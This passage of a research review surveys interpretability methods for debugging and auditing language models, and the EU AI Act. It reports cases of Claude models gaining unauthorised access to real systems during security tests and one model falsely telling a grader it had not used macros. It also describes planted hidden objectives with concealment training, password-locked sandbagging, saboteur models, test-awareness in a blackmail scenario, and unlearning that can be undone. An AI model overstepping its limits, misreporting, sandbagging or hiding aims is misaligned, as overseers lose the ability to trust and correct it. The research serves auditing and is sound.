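Shone and Dunlap treat a neuron as a steering vector that the model switches on in certain contexts, because the neuron always adds the same pattern to the residual stream. Its activation can be used to detect when those contexts occur. To steer the model, a researcher adds the pattern directly, whether or not the neuron is active. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected the neurons, based on the passages that activated them most, automatic descriptions and the words that the J-lens listed for their output.

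The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than trained classifiers. A developer could therefore use neurons to collect the first examples of a fault, then train a classifier on those examples. The neurons also matched trained steering methods, but this result is harder to turn into advice because it doesn't show that they steer as well as a well-written prompt.

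Neurons may be more distinctively useful for finding out what fine-tuning has done. An ordinary neuron keeps its place in the network during fine-tuning, so a researcher can compare it directly with the same neuron in the original model. Shone and Dunlap did this with models that researchers had deliberately given faults. Some had backdoors. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly much more widely, or subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. The comparison helped them find the neurons behind the trained behaviour, and they used it to build methods that search for such behaviour in the weights.

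Fine-tuning has been found to reuse functions that neurons acquired in the original training. An existing description of a neuron may therefore still apply, which makes the new behaviour easier to interpret. But if a fault depends on a neuron with an older, legitimate function, deleting the neuron will damage that function too. A developer might do better to reverse the change that fine-tuning made to the neuron.

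### Knowledge that only seems to be gone

Sometimes the error to correct is dangerous knowledge in the model. Unlearning methods try to remove this knowledge by training the model to forget a chosen collection of texts. Developers then usually test the model with questions on the subject, and a fall in accuracy suggests that the unlearning worked.

A low score after unlearning doesn't show whether the model lost the knowledge or learned not to use it when a question looks like the ones in the test. Shone and Dunlap examined publicly available models that other researchers had trained to forget material on cyberattacks, using the cybersecurity part of WMDP, a 2024 benchmark of hazardous knowledge. They compared the neurons before and after unlearning to see how each family of methods lowered accuracy and whether the facts remained. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge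 rather than remove it.

Shone and Dunlap compare some of these methods to a backdoor that is triggered by the hazardous subject and makes the model fail to answer. Someone with access to the weights could then try to disable the trigger and recover the answers.

Whether a company has to remove the knowledge or can just hide it depends on who has the weights. If the company keeps them private and users can only send prompts, hiding the knowledge may be adequate as long as no prompt avoids the trigger. If it publishes the weights, it has to remove the knowledge. Testing only the model's answers can't distinguish hidden knowledge from removed knowledge, so the retest at the end of debugging has to include the internal states here as well.

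### Why two laboratories changed course

These examples rely on partial knowledge of large models. Interpretability researchers once hoped to reverse-engineer such models completely, but the teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have now both given that goal a lower priority.

Google DeepMind researchers spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping to obtain a readable version of any activation. They judged progress by how well the autoencoders rebuilt activations with a given number of active features. The scores improved, but the researchers couldn't tell what a smaller reconstruction error would let anyone do. Smith and colleagues say that in the first six months they learned little about whether the original hope was realistic.

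The team learned more when it used sparse autoencoders for practical tasks. For example, it had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary one, but this was largely false. Sparse autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning. The team now begins with a proxy task, an objective test on current models that stands in for a goal researchers can't test yet. For instance, making a current model stop treating a scenario as a test is a proxy for doing the same with a much more capable model.

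The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and Smith and colleagues would add complexity only when these have failed. Nanda's team still allows open-ended exploration, but aims to check after two weeks whether an exploratory project has produced anything it can validate on an objective task.

The Sonnet 4.5 case was influential because a simple method solved an urgent problem. Nanda argues that the long effort to reach a nearly complete understanding of models contributed nothing to the solution. He and his colleagues think complete reverse-engineering is still far out of reach and that other work is a better use of their time, but they don't claim that reverse-engineering models completely is impossible or that everyone should stop trying.

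One reply to their announcement objected that nobody can plan scientific breakthroughs this way, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict how their theories would change the world before developing them. The history of interpretability partly supports this objection. Attribution graphs, which confirmed the diagnosis in the tool case, came out of the ambitious programme, and a laboratory that had asked for practical results from the beginning might not have developed them. But the ambitious researchers also had years to show that autoencoders beat simple probes, and for known concepts they didn't. The dispute is mostly about how much of a field's effort should go to work with no immediate test. With two large laboratories moving in the same direction, less effort is left for such work.

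Lindsey set out Anthropic's reasons in December 2026, and they have more to do with what its models have started doing. The team previously aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact, which is close to the philosophers' definition of a mechanistic explanation. It now prioritizes research likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

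Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so developers who debug by reading that reasoning will miss more causes of errors. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic wants to anticipate how training will affect a model's behaviour and to find out why its models have caused real incidents.

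Lindsey also mentions research that characterises "model cognition at different levels of abstraction". A likely example is the July study that introduced the J-lens, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It distinguishes a small set of internal states, which the model can report and use flexibly in reasoning, from a much larger volume of automatic processing. The study describes what these states do in the model as a whole but leaves out most of the neurons and heads that produce them, much as a psychologist can study short-term memory without naming the brain cells involved.

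On that reading, Anthropic is choosing less detailed descriptions, not moving up a hierarchy of parts that researchers have already worked out. Such descriptions can still be good enough to find a fault, as the guess about Russian speakers was. They are less useful for editing weights, which eventually requires finding the components.

### Finding the causes of real incidents

Nanda illustrates why diagnosis matters for safety with a hypothetical model that puts a serious security hole into monitoring software. The model may have intended to weaken the monitoring, or it may have been confused, and the company needs a rigorous account of what happened before it can decide how to respond. In 2026 Anthropic had to answer similar questions about its own models.

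Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic first had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts, and reported three incidents in July. The search had missed a set of transcripts, which included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million (about 2%) that were flagged. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

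All four incidents occurred in tests that the same outside partner had built. One cause lay outside the model. The evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

A separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, shows that such behaviour doesn't depend on a configuration error. The testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and its only task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

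Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two problems with the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Correcting the configuration removes the opportunity but leaves both problems in the model. Anthropic had described both in earlier system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. It named these causes in August, while its detailed analysis was still under way, so it could make the broad diagnosis without a finished account of the models' internal states.

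Internal evidence is more useful for the narrower question of what a model took to be true when it acted. Lindsey, whose team has worked on these investigations, says they often depend on what the model was "thinking" or on which parts of the context drove its decision. A model might attack a real organisation because it believes the target is simulated, or because it gives too little weight to the harm. A developer should work on how the model judges its surroundings in the first case, but that won't help much in the second.

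A developer could begin to separate the two causes without examining the model's internals, by replaying the scenario with a statement that the target is real. If the attacks became rarer, a mistake about the target would be the likelier cause. If they didn't, the model might still be treating the target as simulated, and internal evidence could help to find out. The mistake would remain a plausible cause if the model's activations still represented the scenario as a simulation and steering them away from that representation stopped the attacks. If the attacks continued despite the steering, the developer would have stronger grounds for changing how the model weighs harm to others against completing its task.

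## Auditors: looking for hidden aims and unstated beliefs

The developers who investigated the language fault started with a visible symptom, an answer in Russian that nobody had asked for, but an auditor often has no symptom to start from. The model may have several faults or none, and the auditor has to decide where to look and when to stop. If the search finds nothing, the model may have no faults, or the auditor may have missed them.

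Auditors from outside the company also tend to have less access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) reports that these auditors can often only send prompts and read the answers, and that they get days rather than weeks for testing. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, and the UK's AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

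A developer can correct a suspected cause and see whether the error stops, but an auditor has to convince regulators, customers or the public, who can't repeat the work because much of the evidence is confidential. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues want independent experts to do this work because outsiders have good reason to distrust companies "checking their own homework". In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), AISI tested auditing methods in games that the auditors could win only by identifying the right models and backing each accusation with evidence that scored at least 4 out of 7 for legibility.

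### A model with a hidden objective

In an auditing game, one team gives a model a known fault and another team tries to find it without being told what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known game in 2025. Their model's hidden objective was to exploit errors in reward models, which are networks that score responses by how much people would probably like them. Companies use these scores to train language models. If the scores are systematically biased, a language model can learn to exploit the bias instead of being helpful.

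The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, from harmlessly favouring chocolate in recipes to penalising advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why. Reward models also supposedly gave very low scores to any response saying that flaws in training might affect a model's behaviour, so keeping the objective secret was another way of pursuing it.

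Oddities such as the chocolate were easy to notice, but the auditors had to find the single aim behind dozens of them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams succeeded. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reports that the teams with interpretability tools did much better than the team without access to the training data. That comparison can't separate the value of the tools from the value of the data. The researchers had also trained one of the tools, the sparse autoencoder for the original interpretability audit, on the invented documents, so it may have worked partly as an elaborate way of searching them.

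Some methods that use only a model's outputs also gave clues. When researchers had the model write the user's next message instead of its own, 1.2% of samples revealed something about the biases. When they had it complete a text about "the assistant" in the third person, 11.4% did. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B the same objective. Once the researchers had trained it to resist questioning, both methods revealed almost nothing. The researchers did find that a sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary data had a feature that was active when the model exploited a bias. The feature also responded to chemistry terms, and they don't know whether an auditor would have recognised its importance.

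### AI agents as auditors

A person can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. AI agents can start fresh each time, so researchers can compare tools over many runs. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), single agents solved the Marks game 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were both key to winning.

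Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 with NLAs, which turn activations into English. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the hidden objective, and the auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that did not know about the original game. The auditor could talk to the target and, depending on the run, read NLA descriptions, inspect sparse autoencoder features or search the training data. To win, it had to establish in its report that the target knew its reward-model biases were a documented phenomenon.

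According to Anthropic's summary, agents without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. The agents with an NLA still failed in most runs.

Running more agents helps less than it might seem. If each has a 13% chance of success and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

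1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 75%

But the auditor would then have ten reports, most of them wrong, and would need some way of recognising the right one.

In a typical successful run, the agent got the target to add chocolate to a recipe, then found that the NLA described this as an example of known reward-model biases. The NLA mainly helped agents connect the odd behaviours they discovered to one cause. It did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they discovered.

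Removing the training data made the task much harder for agents without an NLA. With all of the data available, an NLA still improved the results, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any condition. Surprisingly, agents did better with only the data from the first stage of training than with all of it. When they had all the data, they mostly searched the later stages, where they expected to find the cause of bad behaviour. When they had only the first stage, they often searched for "reward model" and found the fictional Oxford study almost at once, so the NLA was close to a distraction.

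An outside auditor should expect less from an NLA than these results suggest. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed the target model's weights to train their NLA, and they chose a layer where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. An NLA at a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models, and an auditor who doesn't know what the fault is can't know which layer to read. The 13% from 2025 and the 12–15% from 2026 also aren't comparable, because the rules for grading reports changed to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. That change was reasonable, since the old rules undervalued such evidence.

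### Measuring unstated suspicion of a test

A model may behave better when it suspects a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, and it may not mention its suspicion. In one of Anthropic's simulations, Claude Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer was going to shut it down and was having an affair. It chose not to blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But an NLA description of its activations included the phrase "constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

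To measure how often this happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the following procedure:

1. Choose 50 random tokens from the model's responses in a conversation.
2. Have the NLA describe the activation at each one.
3. Have another language model check whether any description refers to a test or benchmark. Descriptions of the task's format or subject don't count.
4. Mark the conversation as "aware" if at least one of the 50 descriptions does refer to a test.

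One test measured whether Opus 4.6 would take destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files. The model counted as aware of being tested in 16% of conversations, though it never stated a suspicion. The figure was 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and less than 1% for real conversations on claude.ai. Among 50 of Anthropic's internal coding sessions, the model counted as aware in two, and in both the user was designing tests for AI models.

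These percentages depend heavily on how many tokens the researchers read. If each description has a chance q of mentioning a test, and the descriptions are independent, then

share of conversations marked aware = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

where n is the number of tokens. A share of 26% with 50 tokens means that q is only about 0.6%, and reading 100 tokens would raise the share to about 45%. The measure is therefore suitable for comparing one test with another, but a score of 26% doesn't mean that the model believed it was in a test 26% of the time. In the blackmail test, the measure even gave a lower rate than the model's own written statements, because the sampled tokens seldom fell on the passages where it expressed suspicion.

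Nobody can look up what a model really believes, so the researchers checked the measure indirectly. They changed how likely the model should be to suspect a test, and looked at whether the measure changed with it:

- They compared tests with real use. The measure was above 5% on 10 of 16 tests, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test.
- They steered the model towards or away from its internal representation of being tested. On six tests, the measure rose or fell as expected.
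- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 tests to sound more realistic. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

Comparing tests with real use and rewriting prompts both change the model's input text, so an NLA that merely recognised the style of a test could pass both checks. Steering is the most informative check because it leaves the prompt unchanged, but it shows only that the NLA can detect a direction the researchers have added. Together, the checks are good evidence that the NLA detects information about tests in the activations, but weaker evidence that this information amounts to a belief or affects what the model does.

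Experiments give mixed evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. According to the Opus 4.6 system card, as quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppressing the representation of being tested modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with harmful instructions, but had little effect on other tests. The card adds that the model may use this representation to recognise misuse, in which case the representation would also protect real users. In a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, auditing agents received real system prompts, tools and code to make their tests more convincing. Their success rate in a realism comparison rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the target models cheated about as often as before.

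### Matching the explanation to the access

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three kinds of access to a model. With black-box access, auditors see only outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as activations or the probabilities of possible next words. White-box access also allows auditors to train the model further. A company can disclose information about the training data separately from any of these. It can also let auditors analyse a model's internals through a controlled interface, without handing over the weights.

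More access to a model allows a more detailed explanation, but it doesn't always lead to a better audit. *AuditBench* contains 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An agent that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used only the models' outputs, raised this to 58.0%. For this tool, a helper model wrote many varied openings, and the target model continued them as plain text instead of answering as an assistant.

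Interpretability tools did worse than this overall. They helped with some models, but on average they reduced success on the models trained most strongly in concealment. Agents also failed to use what the tools found. One model cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected answers. A sparse autoencoder identified features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about coding. The tests did not include NLAs.

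AISI's game was about sandbagging, where a model hides its abilities during a test. Taylor and colleagues gave the auditors five models, two of which performed badly unless the prompt contained a password. Using transcripts, prompting and probes, the auditors classified only one model correctly, missing one sandbagging model and accusing all three honest ones. When they could also train the models, they got two right, still fewer than the 2.5 expected from tossing a coin. The probes detected deception in one sandbagging model, but they also reacted to harmless habits, such as double negatives, that the opposing team had planted as distractions.

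Training on a single correct answer restored the full abilities of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. An auditor can still use this method to find out what a model can do, if they don't need to know whether it was sandbagging.

| Access | What the explanation can describe | Experience so far |
|---|---|---|
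| Outputs only | The behaviour of the whole model and the inputs that change it | The best tools in *AuditBench*, but AISI's auditors missed a model trained to imitate a weaker one |
| Activations | What the model represents at a given moment, such as "this is a test" | Useful clues, with false alarms |
| Weights | Which parts produce the behaviour, and what further training brings out | Restored hidden abilities, but did not reliably show which models were hiding them |
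| Training data | How the model came to behave this way | Quickly revealed the fictional Oxford study when agents searched the right part |

### Can tests of behaviour verify safety claims?

In May 2026, Seth and Sankarapu argued that governments now ask for evidence that tests of behaviour cannot provide, such as evidence that a model has no hidden objectives. A model that hides an objective whenever someone tests it leaves the same record as a model that never had one. In terms of odds,

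odds after testing = odds before × P(clean record if there is a hidden aim) / P(clean record if there is none)

If both models always pass, the fraction equals 1 and the tests have told the auditor nothing.

This is correct for a model that never reveals its aim, but testing is more informative if the model is less careful. If it reveals its aim in 1% of tests, the chance that it passes 300 independent tests is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a clean record would cut the odds of a hidden aim roughly twentyfold. The disagreement is therefore largely about how well models can hide their aims. The replication of the Marks game shows that near-perfect concealment is possible, at least against the kinds of questioning tested.

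Seth and Sankarapu also compared the evidence that 21 laws, guidelines and similar documents call for with the access that independent evaluators usually have, and they call the difference the "audit gap". For example, a California bill vetoed in 2024 would have required an outside check on safety. California's 2025 law kept the claims about catastrophic risk but dropped the check. The comparison relies partly on judgement, and the researchers verified only four of the 21 documents against the original legal text. They accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower claims, such as those about bias, or for showing that a model *has* some ability.

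The proposed remedy is a pilot scheme in which companies would support a claim about a model with three kinds of internal evidence: a probe, an experiment that changes activations, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An independent verifier would repeat all three and publish the result, whatever it was. But the scheme covers only claims that can be checked case by case, such as "the model refuses to help make biological weapons". The claim that a model has no hidden objectives can't be checked this way, so the scheme would not settle the question that motivated it.

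The strongest counterevidence comes from audits that used only model outputs. In *AuditBench*, output-only methods beat the interpretability tools meant to make up for their limits. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two normal ones. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations with the models, and a human auditor who reviewed the results classified all five correctly within two hours.

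These successes show that behavioural tests can expose a hidden aim, but showing that there isn't one is harder. None of the three saboteurs had been trained to hide, and one wrote in its reasoning that its "actual hidden goal" was sabotage. The agent's summary identified only one of them, because averaging hid the evidence from individual conversations. In *AuditBench*, even the best tool missed 42% of planted behaviours. Seth and Sankarapu say they would substantially revise their view if evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without internal evidence, but this hasn't happened yet. They therefore make a stronger case that behavioural tests can't certify the absence of a hidden aim than that today's interpretability tools would do much better.

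An auditor who certifies a model also has to trust what the company provides. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, the highest of which would rule out significant deception by the company itself. They think the top two levels are not yet feasible.

### Planted faults and natural ones

Researchers plant faults in models because they can't count what auditors miss without knowing which faults are there. Tests on these models are useful for comparing tools and exposing their weaknesses, such as the probes' reaction to double negatives. They don't show how often the same tools would find a fault that arose on its own.

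The way researchers plant a behaviour can matter as much as the behaviour itself. In *AuditBench*, average success across tools was 51.3% for models that learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had milder training in concealment. It was 22.2% for models that learned the same 14 behaviours from example conversations and had stronger training in concealment. Nobody knows which group is more like a model with a fault that arose naturally.

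Planted faults could be easier to find than natural ones, because training on a narrow task tends to change a small and readable part of a model's activations. But they could also be harder to find, because Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models could do it without planning in their written reasoning, where an auditor might have seen it.

The Marks model had also read documents that described its fault and named it. This probably helps NLAs, because an NLA could find the phrase "reward model biases" ready-made. A model that picked up a bad habit from ordinary training may have no words for it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise a related worry, that a model might be unable to put a backdoor's trigger into words even when other methods can detect it.

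Many games also leave out normal models. In the Marks game and *AuditBench*, every target had a fault, so an auditor could never be wrong to suspect one. Taylor and Treutlein and their colleagues included normal models, which allowed AISI to discover that its auditors accused all of them.

Natural cases avoid these problems, but they have no known correct answer to check an explanation against. In pre-release checks of Claude Mythos Preview, researchers examined a training task that told the model not to use macros, shortcuts that stand for longer pieces of code. The model used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it had not. NLA descriptions suggested that it was trying to mislead the grader. An auditor could have found the macro and the false statement by reading the script, so the NLA added only the possible motive. To test that motive, an auditor could steer the model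 away from its representation of a grader and see whether the false statement disappears.

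## Auditors: would a second analyst reach the same explanation?

An auditor might steer Claude Mythos Preview away from its representation of a grader, see the false statement about the macro disappear, and report that the model was trying to mislead the grader. A second auditor might read a different layer or steer less strongly, and find that the false statement remains. If both followed published methods, a regulator would have little basis for choosing between their reports.

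*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) states the standard for such reports: "An audit means two auditors reach the same conclusion." Running the same program twice with the same settings is a weak test of this, since a computer will normally produce the same result. A much harder test is whether the explanation stays the same when the second analyst chooses other settings that a competent person could defend. Méloux and colleagues had already found that even a tiny network can have many explanations that pass the usual tests. What matters to a regulator is how often choosing a different one would change the report.

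### What the AI Act requires providers to document

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers, which develop an AI system or market it under their own name, and on deployers, which use it. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. The bank's loan network would therefore count as high-risk, and a bank that built its own network would be both provider and deployer.

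The European Commission's text of *Article 11* requires the provider to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. The documentation must be clear enough for authorities to judge whether the system complies, though smaller companies may use a simplified form. *Annex IV*, in the European Commission's text, lists the contents, and several items concern explanation:

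- Point 2(b) covers "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", the main design choices, what the system is meant to optimise and the relevance of its parameters.
- Point 2(e) covers the technical measures that help deployers interpret the system's outputs.
- Point 2(g) covers testing, including tests for discriminatory effects, with dated and signed reports.
- Point 3 covers what the system can and can't do, including its accuracy for particular groups of people.

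The European Commission's *Article 13* requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must also describe any ability the system has to provide information that helps explain its output. *Article 14* of the same text, on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing a system be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the tools available, and to override it. They must also stay aware of the temptation to rely on it automatically.

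None of these provisions mentions circuits. "General logic" appears in a list of design specifications, and a provider could plausibly respond by describing the network's architecture, inputs and training objective. Mechanistic research becomes relevant when a provider also wants to explain how the trained network reaches its decisions.

The duties don't apply yet because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by the product laws in Annex I. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private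 bank that introduces its loan network in early 2027 and keeps its design unchanged might therefore never have to write the file.

Even if the bank writes the file, a second analyst might not examine it before the network goes into use. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of most Annex III systems, including those for credit scoring, assess their own compliance without a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to check products. Where a notified body takes part, the European Commission's *Annex VII* allows it to demand more evidence or run its own tests. But it gets access to the trained model and its parameters only on a reasoned request, after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. Anyone who wants to repeat a circuit analysis needs those parameters from the start. The provider must keep the file available to authorities for 10 years, according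 to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act.

### One task, 15,840 analyses

Mahale tested what would happen if a provider put a circuit into such a file. The model was GPT-2 small, and the task was to complete the familiar sentence about Mary and John. Before the main run, Mahale published the analysis plan and the thresholds for success, and drafted an abstract for each of the two possible outcomes.

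The design is a multiverse analysis, which psychologists developed to find out whether a result survives other reasonable ways of handling the same data. An analyst searching for a circuit has to make seven choices:

- the discovery objective, which is the quantity the search program uses to judge how much each connection matters
- the ablation method
- the corruption, meaning the kind of altered sentence that supplies the replacement values
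- the evaluation metric, which scores the circuits that the search produces
- the threshold, which determines how large a circuit the analyst accepts
- the wording of the prompts
- the random seed, which in this study selects the test sentences.

Every option came from published code. There were seven discovery objectives, but one crashed in every attempt because of a fault in the software library, so six remained. Five ablation methods each worked with four kinds of altered sentence, and two others needed none. With four metrics, three thresholds, two wordings and five seeds, this gives

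6 × (5 × 4 + 2) × 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 15,840

complete sets of choices, which Mahale calls specifications. For 8,279 of them no circuit met the threshold, and the other 7,561 each produced one.

A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement of the kind a provider might file under Annex IV. Mahale didn't use a language model for this because variation in its output would have been impossible to separate from variation in the circuits. The standard statement for a person overseeing the system specified whether the circuit lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers, and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed, depending on how many parts of the model it involved.

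### Flip rate and filing threshold

The flip rate is the probability that two different specifications lead to different statements. If there are N specifications, and n of them lead to a particular statement, then

flip rate = 1 − (sum of n(n − 1) over all statements) / N(N − 1)

Suppose ten analysts examine the bank's loan network. Six write one statement, three write another and one writes a third. Counting each pair in both orders, there are 10 × 9 = 90 pairs, and 6 × 5 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 36 of them agree. The flip rate is 1 − 36/90 = 0.60.

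The filing threshold depends only on the most common statement, which here has a share of 6/10 = 0.60. (It equals the flip rate by coincidence.) Mahale calls a statement filable if

top share ≥ 1 − α

where α is the amount of disagreement that the regulator will tolerate. The loosest tolerance in the study was 0.20, which requires a share of 0.80, so the ten analysts have nothing they could file. If two more of them had joined the majority, for a split of 8, 1 and 1, the statement would have passed, even though 38% of pairs would still have disagreed. The AI Act itself sets no such tolerance. The numbers are Mahale's estimate of what an assessor might accept.

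For GPT-2 small, the statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement (41.1%) placed the behaviour in a distributed circuit in the early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) placed it in a sparse circuit in the late layers.

Mahale considers these two statements contradictory, which is a little too strong. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues traced, early heads detect the repeated name and late heads copy the other one, so each statement describes part of the circuit. A form with room for both stages might have removed some of the disagreement. But a regulator who received only one of the statements would still look for the behaviour in the wrong place half the time.

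Making every analyst choose the same option for one of the seven choices helps less than one might hope:

| Choice that everyone makes alike | Pairs of statements that still differ |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Ablation method | 70.1% |
| Discovery objective | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Corruption | 70.9% |
| Wording of the prompts | 72.3% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |

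The choice that most affects the statements differs from the one that most affects the circuits. The combination of ablation method and corruption accounts for 78.8% of the variation in circuit size, measured on a logarithmic scale, while the metric accounts for only 0.7%. A standards body that looked only at the circuits would probably standardise ablation first, which would hardly make the filed statements more consistent.

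### Does coarser wording help?

One remedy is to include less detail. Mahale wrote statements at three levels of detail for each of two readers, the overseer and a person affected by the decision. The affected person's statements start with the part of the input that mattered most, because Article 86 of the Act gives some people a right to an explanation of decisions about them.

| Reader | Detail | Different statements | Pairs that differ | Share of the most common |
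|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected person | Low | 2 | 39.5% | 72.9% |
| Affected person | Medium | 4 | 66.0% | 48.8% |
| Affected person | High | 8 | 67.4% | 47.9% |
| Overseer | Low | 3 | 57.3% | 47.9% |
| Overseer | Medium | 9 | 73.2% | 41.1% |
| Overseer | High | 12 | 76.8% | 41.1% |

Coarser wording reduced disagreement, but no statement reached the required 80% agreement. The simplest statement for an affected person came closest, and it still differed in 39.5% of pairs. Even that improvement is smaller than it looks, because when only two statements are possible and each is equally common, about half of all pairs will agree by chance, so disagreement can hardly exceed 50%.

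Describing a circuit more abstractly hides disagreement between analysts without resolving it. Two analysts can find circuits that share no connections and still both summarize them as "late layers". Someone who reads only the summaries would think the second analysis confirmed the first.

### Circuit size and random circuits

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. The accepted circuits had between 10 and 10,000 of the model's 32,491 connections, and 60% had exactly 10 or exactly 10,000. This makes the overlap between circuits, the study's most striking result, hard to interpret. Mahale divides the number of connections that two circuits share by the number that appear in either, and the median pair scored 4%. But if a circuit of 10 connections lies entirely inside one of 10,000, their overlap is only 10/10,000, or 0.1%. About 18% of all pairs combined these two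 sizes, so they would have scored close to zero even if the analysts had agreed on the ten most important connections.

Mahale controlled for size in two ways. Removing every mention of size from the overseer's statement, so that it named only the layers, lowered the flip rate from 73.2% to 57.3%. Comparing only circuits with the same number of connections lowered it further, to 27.1%, which is still above the 20% limit Mahale had set in advance. Most of the instability measured by the original 73.2% flip rate therefore reflects the lack of an agreed rule for how large a circuit should be.

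To test whether the circuits were better than chance, Mahale drew 1,000 sets of random circuits with the same mixture of sizes. The random circuits seemed to do better at first, with a flip rate of 67.7%. But a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every attention head and block of neurons in the model, so it always leads to the same statement. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size, using the standard statement, the flip rate was 27.5% for the discovered circuits and 42.3% for the random ones. The search methods find something real about the model, but two analysts could still easily give different explanations of it.

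### How far the result reaches

Mahale studied one small model and one task, and acknowledges that the flip rate could be higher or lower in a larger model. As of August 2026, Mahale had preregistered a replication on another small model, Pythia-160m, but had not yet run it.

Even for GPT-2 small, 73.2% is the probability that two specifications drawn at random from the list would disagree, with every option counted equally, not the probability that two real auditors would. Real analysts would probably agree more often because they tend to copy the default settings of popular tools, but that agreement would be weak evidence since it would come from a shared habit. However, the list contains only what one software library offers, and other defensible methods might add to the disagreement.

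A critic could also object that many of the circuits were too poor to file. Comprehensiveness, which measures how much the behaviour degrades without the circuit, rejected only 13 of 3,960 specifications, while the other metrics each rejected between 63% and 78%, so about half of the statements rest on comprehensiveness alone. The smallest circuits gave the right answer for only about 51% of sentences, barely better than guessing between two names. An analyst who tested whether a circuit is sufficient for the task, as well as necessary, would not have filed them.

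However, leaving out the smallest circuits probably wouldn't make the filing reliable. Every circuit with 5,000 or 10,000 connections led to the same statement, which lowers the average flip rate for circuits of equal size. Mahale's results for each size imply a flip rate of about 46% for circuits of 20 to 2,000 connections, almost the same as for circuits of 10.

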